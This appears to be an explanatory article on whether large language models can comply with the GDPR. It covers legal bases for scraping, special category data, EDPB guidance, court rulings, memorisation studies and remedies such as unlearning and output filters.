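# The legal scholars' debate over the GDPR and large language models

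## What the GDPR requires and where a language model meets it

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), adopted in 2016, is the European Union's general law on the use of information about people. It has applied since May 2018, including to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services, paid or free, to people inside it. A large language model is a program that produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from public websites and a good deal of it about people. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data in its chatbot ChatGPT. Legal scholars, practitioners and regulators have argued ever since over whether such a model can comply with the GDPR at all.

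### The basic terms

Personal data means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", whom the law calls the data subject. In an invented example, a member of a cycling forum with the screen name gravelhound writes in 2016 that Ilse Verbrugghen, who had the repair shop in Ostend, went bankrupt last spring, not long after her epilepsy diagnosis. Anyone can read the post without logging in. Verbrugghen does have epilepsy, but she sold the shop and never went bankrupt. Both of the post's claims about her are personal data, because the definition covers information whether or not it is true, secret or important. The diagnosis is also special category data, a more strictly regulated class that covers health, politics, religion, sexual orientation and similar matters. Article 9 bans processing such data unless one of its listed exceptions applies. The screen name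 is also personal data, about a second data subject, if someone can link it to the person behind it.

Processing is nearly anything one can do with data, from collecting and storing it to disclosing and erasing it. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how this happens. It carries most of the duties and must be able to show that it meets them. A firm that only follows a controller's instructions is a processor. With training data, it can be hard to tell which firm is the controller. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this in a consultation draft of July 2026, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Under the draft, a developer that hires another firm to copy web pages on its documented instructions will generally be the controller. If the developer takes over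 a dataset that someone else has already scraped, each is, as a rule, responsible for its own part of the processing.

A controller needs a legal basis for whatever it does with personal data. Article 6(1) lists six: consent, a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest. The controller must also follow the principles in Article 5. It must collect data only for specified purposes (purpose limitation), use no more than those purposes require (data minimisation), keep the data accurate, and treat people fairly and openly.

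All of this applies even though the forum is public. Article 2 lists the activities that fall outside the law, such as purely household ones, and using published information is not among them. Other provisions would make little sense if it were. Article 14 requires a controller to tell people whether it got their data from publicly accessible sources, and Article 9 lifts its ban for data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". According to the EDPB, people do not consent to scraping by putting something online, and a site does not consent on their behalf by lacking a robots.txt file, which an operator can use to ask automated visitors to keep out. The fact that data is public can still be one consideration when a controller weighs its own interest against other people's.

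### A forum post in five stages

The EDPB set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in April 2023 so that national authorities could exchange information on their investigations. Its report, published on 24 May 2024, divides the processing into five stages: collecting training data, pre-processing them, training, prompts and answers, and further training on prompts. Hannah Ruschemeier's *Generative AI and data protection* (2025) uses three steps (collection, training and application), and the EDPB later used two phases, development and deployment. The five-stage division is useful because a company may be able to justify its processing at one stage but not at the next.

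Collection begins when a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, copies the Ostend thread. From then on the developer needs a legal basis for holding data about Verbrugghen, and an exception under Article 9 for the information about her epilepsy. Article 14 also requires a controller that got data from someone other than the data subject to tell that person, within a month, who it is, why it wants the data, its legal basis, and where the data came from. A company that has copied a billion pages cannot write to everyone mentioned in them, but Article 14(5)(b) waives this duty when giving notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

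The EDPB gives two examples of how far that excuse extends. A developer that gathers twenty years of forum and social media pages without direct identifiers may publish a general notice on its website. A developer that trains a model on the recent discussions of a closed group of 5,000 people, with full names and email addresses, must inform each of them. Verbrugghen's case fits neither example well, because the post is old and one among millions but names her in full. Ruschemeier is stricter and doubts that operators can claim excessive effort if they knew before they built the model that they could not handle individual requests for information.

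Pre-processing is the cleaning of the raw text, and data minimisation is especially important at this stage. The taskforce wanted measures to delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training starts, according to GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. Filters do this fairly well for anything with a fixed format, such as telephone or social security numbers. A name and an illness in an ordinary sentence have no such format, so the post may well get through. Chiara (2025) reports that OpenAI told the Garante it excluded sites with large volumes of personal data and used software to remove personal information. A cycling forum is not an obvious site to exclude. The duty of accuracy also applies, and the EDPB recommends date stamps and spot checks, but a spot check is unlikely to reveal that Verbrugghen sold her shop.

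During training, software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the model predicts each next word in the text a little better. The post is not stored as a record that someone could look up and delete. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) describes the weights as representing statistical relationships, from which people can sometimes still extract the original information. Whether the finished model therefore contains personal data is disputed. Training on the post is processing either way, so the developer needs a legal basis and a purpose it can state for this step too.

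Then a user asks the chatbot who Ilse Verbrugghen is. The answer may repeat the bankruptcy or invent something new, because the model generates likely words without checking them against a record. In both cases the company is processing her data, and for Ruschemeier it does not matter whether the answer is correct. The duties of accuracy and fairness matter most here. The taskforce asked for an explicit warning to users that the text may be biased or made up. But GRIP reports that it also held that controllers should not shift the risks of their business onto data subjects, which suggests that a warning alone is not enough.

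The last stage is further training on what users type. Say a former customer pastes in a letter about Verbrugghen's illness and asks for help with a reply. The customer is entitled to a notice under Article 13, which covers data that a controller collects directly from the person concerned. Article 14 again applies to Verbrugghen. The taskforce insisted that OpenAI tell users clearly that it trains on their prompts, even though OpenAI lets them opt out. OpenAI also could not defend itself by saying that it had forbidden users to enter personal data, since people will do so sooner or later. The legal basis for this stage is less settled. Ruschemeier accepts only consent as a basis for training on prompts, and points out that a user cannot consent on behalf of a third person. According to GRIP, the Garante had objected to contract as a basis, which left OpenAI with consent or legitimate interest.

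### Why scraping comes down to legitimate interest

The choice of legal basis is narrower for scraped text. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and expressed by a clear act. A scraper has no contact with Verbrugghen and probably does not know that she is in the data, so it cannot ask her. Even if it obtained her consent, she could withdraw it at any time. Gravelhound's agreement would not help, because one person cannot consent for another. Contract is not available either, because Article 6(1)(b) covers only contracts to which the data subject is a party, and Verbrugghen has signed nothing. No law obliges a company to scrape the web, nobody's life depends on it, and a private developer does not ordinarily perform a public task.

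That leaves legitimate interest, which permits processing without consent if the interest is lawful and real, the processing is necessary for it, and the data subjects' interests do not outweigh it. Ruschemeier considers consent logically excluded. The EDPB, more cautiously, says the other bases are generally less likely to apply. The law firm Philip Lee found in 2024 that Meta, Anthropic and Mistral, like OpenAI, cited legitimate interest.

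The EDPB stresses that the right to object applies whenever a controller relies on legitimate interest, and an objection can lead to a duty to erase the data. Legitimate interest is also not among the exceptions in Article 9, so it cannot by itself justify processing Verbrugghen's epilepsy diagnosis. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves does not apply either, because it was gravelhound who published the diagnosis.

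### Rights, powers and the authorities that use them

The law gives Verbrugghen several rights against the developer, which normally has a month to respond:

- Under Article 15 she can ask whether it processes data about her, and if so obtain a copy and any available information on their source.
- Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected.
- She can demand erasure under Article 17 on certain grounds, among them that the processing was unlawful, though exceptions protect freedom of expression and some other interests.
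- Article 21 allows her to object, for reasons connected with her own situation, to processing that rests on legitimate interest, and the company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue.

If that doesn't work, she can complain to a data protection authority. Every EU country has at least one, and Article 58(2) gives them all the same corrective powers. An authority can warn a company about planned processing or reprimand it for a breach. It can order the company to grant a person's request, to bring its processing into line by a deadline, to notify people of a data breach, or to correct or erase data. It can limit or ban processing, temporarily or permanently. The press usually calls a temporary limitation a suspension or a ban. The authority can also impose a fine, withdraw certifications, and suspend transfers of data abroad.

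Under the one-stop-shop rule, the data protection authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border processing. The other authorities concerned see its draft decision and can object, and if the disagreement persists, the EDPB settles it with a binding decision under Article 65. The rule applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU. Ruschemeier notes that OpenAI had none until the beginning of 2024, so every national authority could proceed against it on its own territory. OpenAI now has an office in Dublin.

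Ireland's authority is the lead for many of the largest technology companies, and this goes some way to explain Opinion 28/2024. On 4 September 2024 it asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, because the national authorities had no common position and people across the EU were affected. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) also had many AI complaints of its own to decide. It put four questions:

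1. When does a model count as anonymous?
2. How can a company justify developing a model on the basis of legitimate interest?
3. How can it justify using a model on that basis?
4. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, what follows for its later use?

The EDPB adopted its answer, Opinion 28/2024, on 17 December 2024. Such an opinion gives authorities a framework and does not rule on any company, but authorities must take "utmost account" of it. In *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models*, Jambert and De Cicco (2025) point to a binding decision as the possible next step. The EDPB expressly left special category data and some other topics outside its analysis.

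### Bulk data and open purposes

Ruschemeier argues that the problems at the various stages all stem from the design of the law. The GDPR protects people by giving them some control over their own data, which works only if somebody can identify the data, the person and the step in the processing. Part of the argument is that training sets are too large for anyone to review by hand or to sort reliably into ordinary and special category data. Consent and notice both depend on such sorting, and collecting data on this scale also conflicts with data minimisation.

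The rest of the argument is that a person's protection under the GDPR depends on who uses the data, in what setting and for what purpose, while a general-purpose model has no single use. Ruschemeier mentions versions of ChatGPT that give laundry advice, suggest recipes or help someone negotiate, and outside companies can build further products on the same model. This makes it hard to say which data the purpose requires, or whether a new use is compatible with the purpose for which gravelhound wrote the post.

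In its 2026 guidelines, the EDPB accepts that a scraper may be unable to tell exactly whose data it holds, and that informing everyone can be objectively impossible, but it does not conclude that training is unlawful. It interprets data minimisation as ruling out unnecessary data, not large volumes as such. It also allows a developer that has not yet settled on a use to describe the model's objective, for instance whether it is commercial or for research. Both interpretations tie the GDPR's requirements less closely to individual items of data and individual uses.

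I think the central question is whether the GDPR allows this, and its text supports both answers. Article 14 excuses a controller from giving notice when doing so would take disproportionate effort, and Article 11 doesn't require a controller to identify people solely to comply with the law. But under Article 11, the rights of access, correction and erasure apply again once Verbrugghen supplies details that identify her, and the company again has to deal with one person and one post. Ruschemeier concludes that the solutions may have to come partly from outside data protection law.

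The legal debate has concentrated on three questions. Can legitimate interest justify copying the web to train a commercial model? What can access, correction and erasure mean for a model and its answers? Is it proportionate for an authority to suspend a service while still investigating? On all three, it matters whether a critic claims that a particular company broke the rules or that no such model can meet them. If OpenAI failed to publish a proper notice, it can publish one, and its failure is not evidence that Mistral broke the rules. If Article 17 requires a developer to remove one woman's diagnosis from a model's weights, and no developer can reliably do that, then every company with such a model has a problem that a better privacy policy will not solve.

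## Whether legitimate interest can justify scraping and training

A developer that relies on legitimate interest must pass all three steps of the test in Article 6(1)(f): interest, necessity and balancing. Scholars draw many of their arguments about training data from *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), a July 2023 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice applied the test to Meta's advertising business.

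### The interest

The Dutch data protection authority long held that an interest is legitimate only if the law recognises it, which ruled out purely commercial interests. It fined the Dutch tennis association on this basis for selling members' details to sponsors. The association went to court, and on 4 October 2024 the Court of Justice rejected the authority's view in C-621/22, holding that a commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it is not against the law.

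That settles most of step one. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the EDPB gave developing a conversational assistant as an example of an interest that may qualify. Taner Kuru, in *Lawfulness of the mass processing of publicly accessible online data* (2024), had expected OpenAI to pass this step even before the tennis ruling, because the Court had accepted in the Meta case that improving a product can be a legitimate interest. Ruschemeier also accepts the economic interest in principle, but argues that an interest pursued through structural infringements, for instance of copyright, cannot be legitimate. If so, the answer under the GDPR depends partly on unresolved copyright disputes.

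A developer might also rely on the public's interest in information. In its 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, the Court counted internet users' access to information in favour of search engines, and the legal scholar Krönke argued in 2023 that the same reasoning applies to training a model. Ruschemeier replies that it cannot cover models that people must pay to use, and that the two technologies differ too much, because a search engine can delete or correct a reference, whereas a model composes a new text for every question. The objection about payment does not apply to a free chatbot. The objection about correction is more serious, but it concerns how much harm the processing does, which belongs to the third step.

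### Necessity

Processing is necessary if it serves the interest and no less intrusive method would work equally well. The Court links this step to data minimisation. Kuru considers it self-evident that OpenAI's scraping breaches that principle, because it is massive in scale and does not distinguish between types of data. Kuru also quotes the opposite view of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which saw little evidence that anyone could develop generative AI with smaller, proprietary databases. Kuru replies that the question is still open, and that developers have sought more data when they could have tried to manage with less. Kuru finds it very unlikely that OpenAI would pass the necessity test.

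The outcome of the necessity test depends largely on how the developer describes its goal. If the goal is the most capable general-purpose model possible, almost any text helps a little, so the test excludes almost nothing. Ruschemeier lists alternatives to scraping nearly the whole internet, such as data donations, workable consent schemes and collection by the developer itself, but concedes that none would provide data as broad.

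The EDPB now takes a position between these. It accepts large volumes of data in themselves, but says that narrowing the collection criteria "may be crucial" to passing the test and that pseudonymised or synthetic data may be a less intrusive substitute. This weakens Kuru's argument from scale. A critic now has to show that particular kinds of data were unnecessary, which may well be possible for the post about Ilse Verbrugghen, since a model can learn Dutch from a cycling forum without learning which shopkeeper in Ostend has epilepsy.

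### The balance, and who can opt out

The third step depends mainly on what people could reasonably expect and how the processing may affect them. Kuru argues that people did not know that OpenAI was scraping their data and could not have expected it, because large language models were so new. ChatGPT has also produced false and sometimes defamatory statements about individuals. Kuru adds that people may publish less if they fear that models will infer details of their private lives, and cites the lawsuits against developers as proof of such concerns. The lawsuits are weak evidence for this, because an author who sues over unpaid use of a book has not necessarily stopped writing. Kuru accepts that OpenAI could still rely on legitimate interest if it collected less data and added effective safeguards.

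Ruschemeier raises a more basic doubt, that the test requires weighing individual interests nobody can identify at the scale of the web. Regulators and courts have responded by weighing interests by category. The EDPB wants a developer to consider the kind of website, whether the person published the data, whether the site tries to keep scrapers out, and whether the person is a child or a public figure. People can expect scraping when they upload material to an open platform that warns them about it, but not when the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and expressly forbids AI training.

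Categories make the test workable, but they handle unusual cases badly. The post about Verbrugghen is old and sits on an open forum, so it looks fairly harmless by most of these criteria, even though it discloses an illness and someone else wrote it.

An opt-out could make up for some of this. The argument for it is that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban on training with web data, while an opt-out protects those who care most and lets the rest of the processing go ahead. The EDPB suggests going further than the right to object in Article 21, which requires people to give personal reasons. A developer could let people object before collection and without conditions, or keep an opt-out list where people identify themselves and the sites concerned.

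An opt-out is weak because people can use it only if they know about the processing. When Meta decided to train on its users' posts, it could notify them in its apps and by email. Even a severe critic, Paulina Jo Pesch, grants in *AI hot mess* (2025) that this gave them "a level of user agency currently unmatched by its rivals". A scraper has no user account through which to notify Verbrugghen.

### The objection from Article 9

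Kuru regards all of this as possibly beside the point, because the data include special categories. The argument has three steps:

1. Sensitive data include data from which someone can infer a sensitive fact. In C-184/20, a Lithuanian case about declarations of interests that officials had to make, the Court held that the name of a person's spouse or partner can count, because it may reveal sexual orientation.
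2. If a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time of collection, Article 9 covers the whole set. In paragraph 89 of the Meta judgment, the Court held that one sensitive item is enough.
3. The processing is therefore prohibited unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies, and only two look usable: explicit consent, and data that people have manifestly made public themselves.

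A scraper cannot obtain explicit consent from millions of strangers. The exception for published data is narrow, because the Court requires a clear affirmative act by which the person meant to reach the general public. Kuru concludes that a post does not qualify merely because a platform made it public by default. The Court has also ruled out the defences that the developer had no interest in anyone's health and that the information is wrong.

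Paragraph 89 would apply to a general scrape even without the step about inference, because the web contains plenty of explicit diagnoses. The step matters because a developer might hope to avoid the paragraph by filtering those diagnoses out first, which becomes hopeless if a spouse's name is also sensitive. Kuru does go too far in treating Article 9 as a replacement for Article 6, since a developer needs to satisfy both.

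### The search-engine answer

Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm, lawyers at Morrison Foerster, object in *Using special categories of data for training LLMs* that this strict reading of Article 9 "essentially amounts to a ban on LLMs". A model needs information about politicians' political opinions, and newspapers often publish such information without the politicians having made it public first.

They rely on *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a September 2019 case about people who wanted Google to remove links to pages containing sensitive information about them. None of the exceptions in Article 9 fitted a search engine well. The Court's advocate general, who advises it on cases, wrote that checking every page in advance was "neither possible nor desirable". The Court held that the ban applies to a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator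 examines a link when the person concerned asks for its removal, and may keep it if freedom of information requires that.

Moerel and Storm see a model's developer in the same position, because others published the data first and the harm arises when the model outputs it in answer to a user's question. They conclude that the developer should deal with requests to block or delete output but need not vet every page beforehand.

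The analogy with search engines is weakest once someone asks for their data to be removed. A search engine can largely resolve the request by removing a link, while a developer cannot easily take a fact out of a trained model. A search engine also helps users find a page they can check for themselves. The argument from public figures gives little support to a developer that has scraped the post about Verbrugghen. Moerel and Storm themselves question whether there is any legitimate interest in having private individuals' data in a model's answers.

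### The Cologne ruling

In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its models on what adult users in the EU had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction on 12 May, and the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May.

The court accepted Meta's interest as legitimate because Meta had concretely described its aim of building an assistant adapted to regional habits. It found the processing necessary because no alternative was sufficiently reliable, and it declined to set requirements that nobody could meet. It then weighed the consequences in general terms rather than person by person. The posts were already visible to anyone, and the court thought a single fact about one person would probably disappear in the mass of data. Users could have expected AI training only on what they posted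 from 26 June 2024, the starting date in an earlier announcement by Meta. For older posts, the court relied on users' ability to object or make their accounts private.

People who appear in someone else's posts have no such option. The court acknowledged this but still ruled for Meta because it considered the risk to those people low.

On Article 9, the judges accepted that the dataset was bound to contain sensitive data, and they quoted the rule about mixed datasets. They applied the exception for data "manifestly made public" to what users had posted about themselves. For data about other people, they relied on *GC and Others* and held that the ban needs "activation" by a request from the person concerned. They also cited the EU's AI Act of 2024, whose preamble includes leadership in trustworthy AI as a goal. They reasoned that the legislature knew such models need vast amounts of data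 and made no special rule for sensitive data collected by accident, so it cannot have thought such training illegal. heise online's *Cologne ruling* notes that the judges were not entirely sure of this part and left a referral to the Court of Justice for the main proceedings.

Pesch first criticizes the court's evidence. The court relied on a Meta manager's informal statements, which it treated as affirmations in lieu of an oath, and on a one-page press release that the Irish authority had issued the night before the hearing. The judgment never mentions Llama, the general-purpose model that Meta was training, so the court could hardly assess what others might do with it. Pesch also objects that legitimate interest is no basis for processing special category data. That is correct, but the court did not quite claim otherwise, since it held that the ban on processing such data had not yet taken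 effect. The court's reasoning is weaker where it sets aside the Meta judgment as a case about advertising, because paragraph 89 of that judgment is worded as a general rule about datasets.

The ruling gives other developers only limited support. It was an interim decision after a summary review, in which Meta had to show only that its facts were more likely true than not. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) finds important points of reference in it for companies that want to train on user or customer data, but the court remarked that scraping would intrude much more on people's rights, because Meta's safeguards would not work there. A second application, in Schleswig-Holstein, failed that August for lack of urgency, so the court there did not rule on the substance.

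### The EDPB's guidelines of July 2026

The data protection authorities had meanwhile diverged. Moerel and Storm report that the Dutch authority took the position in 2024 that scraping is almost always unlawful. France's authority had been more accommodating. In an example Kuru quotes, it says that an organisation may have a legitimate interest in collecting public comments from forums and blogs to train a system that predicts how the public will like works of art. Ireland's authority let Meta proceed with added safeguards and asked for a report on how well they worked. The Hamburg authority told the Cologne court that it accepted necessity in principle but had doubts about data such as credit card numbers and number plates. Pesch reports that it also announced urgent measures against Meta at the hearing, then dropped them after the judgment for the sake of a consistent European position.

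The EDPB confirmed in Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can in principle support training, and warned that scraping without safeguards can affect people significantly. Its draft Guidelines 03/2026 are more concrete. In Example 6, a company cannot rely on legitimate interest when it collects voice recordings from the web to build and sell a voice generator and does nothing to protect the data or prevent malicious use. The developer of a text model in Example 7 generally can, but it takes many precautions. It uses only freely accessible material that the data subjects have manifestly made public, and leaves out works whose copyright holders object. It also limits memorisation and problematic output, helps people exercise their rights, and names its sources.

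Few general scrapes would match Example 7, because forums, news sites and blogs contain many statements about other people, and a crawler cannot tell whether someone disclosed their own illness or another person did. Most commercial training therefore falls between the two examples, where the developer has to argue its own case. The EDPB adds that a measure the law already requires does not count as mitigation, but its own list of mitigating measures includes excluding certain data and sources, which it also recommends for data minimisation.

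For special category data, the EDPB accepts that *GC and Others* can be relevant, on four conditions:

- The processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine.
- The developer processes sensitive data only incidentally and does not seek them.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell whether and to what extent the material includes such data, and so to prevent their collection.
- The developer does what its responsibilities, powers and capabilities allow to prevent their dissemination.

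To meet the last condition, the developer must set precise collection criteria in advance, apply filters and exclude sites that by their nature contain sensitive data. After collection, it must delete sensitive data as soon as it identifies them, including when a person plausibly points them out. It must also test whether attackers can extract them from the model, filter and monitor the output, and respond when the filter misses sensitive data.

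This is much stricter than the Cologne ruling, under which Article 9 takes effect for third parties only when one of them complains. It is more lenient than the taskforce's 2024 position, which Moerel and Storm describe as being that developers should filter out sensitive data before training. The EDPB does not decide whether training a language model is similar enough to running a search engine. Ruschemeier and Krönke disagree on this point, as do Moerel and Storm and the stricter authorities. The EDPB's discussion of special category data also does not address paragraph 89. If the Court of Justice finds the two activities too different, a developer that has taken every measure on the list will still lack an exception.

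### Codifying the law or changing it

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to resolve this by legislation. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would add two provisions on AI to the GDPR. Article 88c would state that developing and operating an AI system can be a legitimate interest. Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for special category data that end up in AI training despite measures to avoid them. The developer would have to remove such data when it finds them or, if removal would take disproportionate effort, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties.

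Article 88c would largely codify existing law. The EDPB and the Cologne court already accept legitimate interest as a basis for training, the tennis ruling allows commercial interests to count as legitimate, and the new article would keep the necessity and balancing steps. It would add an unconditional right to object, so people would no longer have to give the reasons that Article 21 requires. But a court might give the developer's interest more weight once the GDPR names it, much as the Cologne judges drew on the aims of the AI Act.

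The proposed Article 9(2)(k) would add the exception missing from Kuru's argument, so a developer would no longer have to show that it resembles a search engine. The proposal is also in tension with the Cologne court's inference that the legislature saw no need for such a rule. The practical duties would be close to those the EDPB already lists, so a careful developer might not have to do much differently, but it could rely on a statute instead of a disputed analogy.

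Supporters value that certainty, and some distrust the regulators who would otherwise decide. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommends both provisions and criticizes an enforcement culture "resistant to the idea that 'personal data' has meaningful limits". Latvia objected in March 2026, in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality. The objection has force, because a company that kept Verbrugghen's diagnosis in an ordinary database would need her explicit consent or another exception, while an AI developer that had collected it incidentally could rely on the new exception.

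The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were sceptical in the spring. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the civil rights network EDRi, welcomed a first compromise draft that dropped other far-reaching changes, including a new definition of personal data. A second draft, dated 15 April, opposed Article 88c outright. Agence Europe reported this under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, which overstates the effect. Removing Article 88c alone would leave Article 6(1)(f) unchanged, and developers could still rely on it. No amendment can take effect until the Council and the European Parliament agree on the same wording. Until then, the legality of processing incidental sensitive data depends on how broadly *GC and Others* applies, which only the Court of Justice can settle.

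## How access, correction and erasure can apply to a model

A company with a legal basis for training must still answer requests for access, correction and erasure. If Ilse Verbrugghen makes one, the company can edit or delete the forum thread in its stored dataset, provided it can find the thread. Her rights extend to the trained model only if the model contains personal data, and the authorities disagree about whether it does.

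### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that a large language model does not contain personal data. Before training, software splits text into fragments called tokens. In the authority's example, the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training sets the relationships between tokens, so that "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would make *Mühe*, the German word for effort. The authority concludes that the model retains patterns of language and no information about anyone called Mia Müller. It contrasts tokens with data that the Court of Justice has recognised as personal, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one.

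Models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. The authority's separate answer to this relies on the Court's case law, under which a way of identifying someone does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate time, money and labour. One published attack cost only $200 in queries, but it took 25 million of them, and the researchers compared the results with nine terabytes of text. Getting past a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany. On this view, people can demand access, correction and erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and they have rights over the training data, but they have none over the model itself.

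Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, reject this because the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR. A JPEG or MP3 file is personal data if it identifies someone, even though nobody can read it directly. A model also differs from a statistical report, to which Denmark's authority had compared it, because a user can type in a name and get back facts about that person. An answer does not have to be accurate to count as personal data. The point about format seems decisive against the argument from tokens, because that argument would also exempt an ordinary text file, whose single letters carry no information about anyone. Nolte and colleagues add that they edited a fact inside a model, and infer that the model had stored it. However, the fact was the surname of the US president, which is poor evidence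 about what models store on little-known people.

How much models retain about less prominent people can be tested. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a simple test on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The experimenters prompted it 5,000 times with an email header whose sender, recipient and subject lines were blank. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses that occur in the Enron emails, which were part of the model's training data. This took far less effort than the attack Hamburg had in mind. The experimenters needed the training data to tell real addresses from invented ones, which is consistent with Hamburg's argument, but Verbrugghen would not need that data to recognise her own diagnosis.

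Other results suggest much less retention. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested multilingual models in 32 languages. They checked whether clues in the prompt explained the successes, since an email address can often be guessed from a person's name and employer. Given the 100 tokens that came before each address in the training text, their largest model completed 1.08% of the addresses correctly. The prompt overlapped with 90% of the address on average when the model succeeded and 50% when it failed. When there was little overlap, the model almost never succeeded. In a similar test in *Private Memorization Editing* (2025), however, GPT-J completed 16% of the addresses correctly.

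Clues of this kind cannot explain the 374 addresses, because an empty header contains no name. The models and their training data differ, and retention evidently varies a great deal between them. It also varies between people. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 models on 200 people from the database Wikidata, checking whether each model ranked true facts about them, such as occupation and birthplace, above 100 false alternatives. Under a strict measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 38.8% of cases for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known ones. One of Mistral's models retained none of the tested facts about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. All 200 have a Wikidata entry, so models would probably retain even less about someone like Verbrugghen.

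The EDPB adopted a test that allows for such differences. In Opinion 28/2024 it left it to the authorities to decide case by case whether a particular model is anonymous. A model designed to supply data about people in its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, never is. For any other model, two likelihoods must be insignificant:

- that someone can extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
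- that such data come out in reply to queries, whether or not the user was looking for them

This must hold for every data subject, given all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An authority considers the training data, how the developer releases the model, the cost and time involved, and the available technology. The developer must supply evidence. GPT-J would fail because of the Enron addresses, while a closed and well-defended model might pass.

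The opinion carries more weight than Hamburg's text, which is only a discussion paper. In a July 2025 press release announcing a consultation, Germany's federal commissioner also wrote that models can reproduce personal information verbatim (BfDI, 2025). The Swiss law firm VISCHER had proposed a relative test in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), based on the perspective of the people who write the prompts and see the answers. The EDPB's test is stricter because it also covers attackers and people who obtain the model by accident, but it still applies to the model as a whole. A model can fail that test because it leaks Enron addresses and still retain nothing about Verbrugghen, so her rights might apply to a model that holds nothing of hers to correct.

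### A wrong date of birth

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

The main difficulty with access under Article 15 is identifying the source of the data. The complaint alleges that OpenAI did not disclose what data led to the false date. There may have been no such data, because a model can produce a plausible date that appears nowhere in its training text.

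The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), which concerns another case, gives the clearest account of what OpenAI says it can do. A complainant in the Netherlands had asked for all personal data about them that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data are unstructured and that, unlike a search engine, it has no index by person. It could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but this would miss other mentions, and it did not find the complainant's. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The complainant had been dissatisfied with an earlier reply but did not answer the authority's last enquiry, so the authority treated the matter as resolved. It did not rule that such a search satisfies Article 15. A search for Verbrugghen's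 email address would not find gravelhound's post, which contains only her name.

A developer could also query the model itself. Nolte and colleagues suggest using structured prompts, or prompts that the person proposes, with a warning that the results are approximate and may be invented. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, built a tool for this kind of audit and applied it to eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The method shows what a model tends to output about a name, which may differ from what it learned about the person.

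Rectification under Article 16 would mean that ChatGPT gives Schrems's correct date of birth, or at least stops giving the wrong one. Schrems asked OpenAI to stop the wrong answers, and OpenAI replied that this was impossible. Erasure would go further for the dataset and the model, because OpenAI would have to find the date and remove it. Erasure might be easier for the answers alone, because ChatGPT could decline to give any date of birth for Schrems.

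The complaint has moved slowly. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, the Austrian authority first attempted conciliation. OpenAI replied to the access request in June 2024, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In September the authority concluded that it was not solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 the complaint reached a complaints unit at the Irish authority. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the organisation's cases, still showed it as pending in October 2026.

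In March 2025, noyb (2025) filed a second complaint, with Norway's authority, about a much more damaging invention. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian user, that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. noyb alleges a breach of the accuracy principle and wants OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model, or train it further to change its behaviour. Ireland had taken over as lead authority by June 2025, and this complaint was also pending in November 2026.

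### Four possible remedies

In *Models in the dark* (2026), Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues compared the available techniques with what the rights to rectification and erasure require. They found that developers cannot yet meet many of the GDPR's requirements in practice.

| Remedy | What it changes | Cost | Where it fails | Articles 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the dataset | Future models | Low once someone finds the text | Leaves the current model as it is | Covers the dataset only |
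| Output filter | Answers | Low | Users get round it, and it may block too much | Not erasure for Graßhoff and colleagues; possibly enough for Nolte and colleagues |
| Machine unlearning | Some or all weights | Medium | Traces remain, and other abilities suffer | Disputed, because it is hard to verify |
| Retraining | All weights | Very high | Does not stop invented answers | Widely considered the most compliant |

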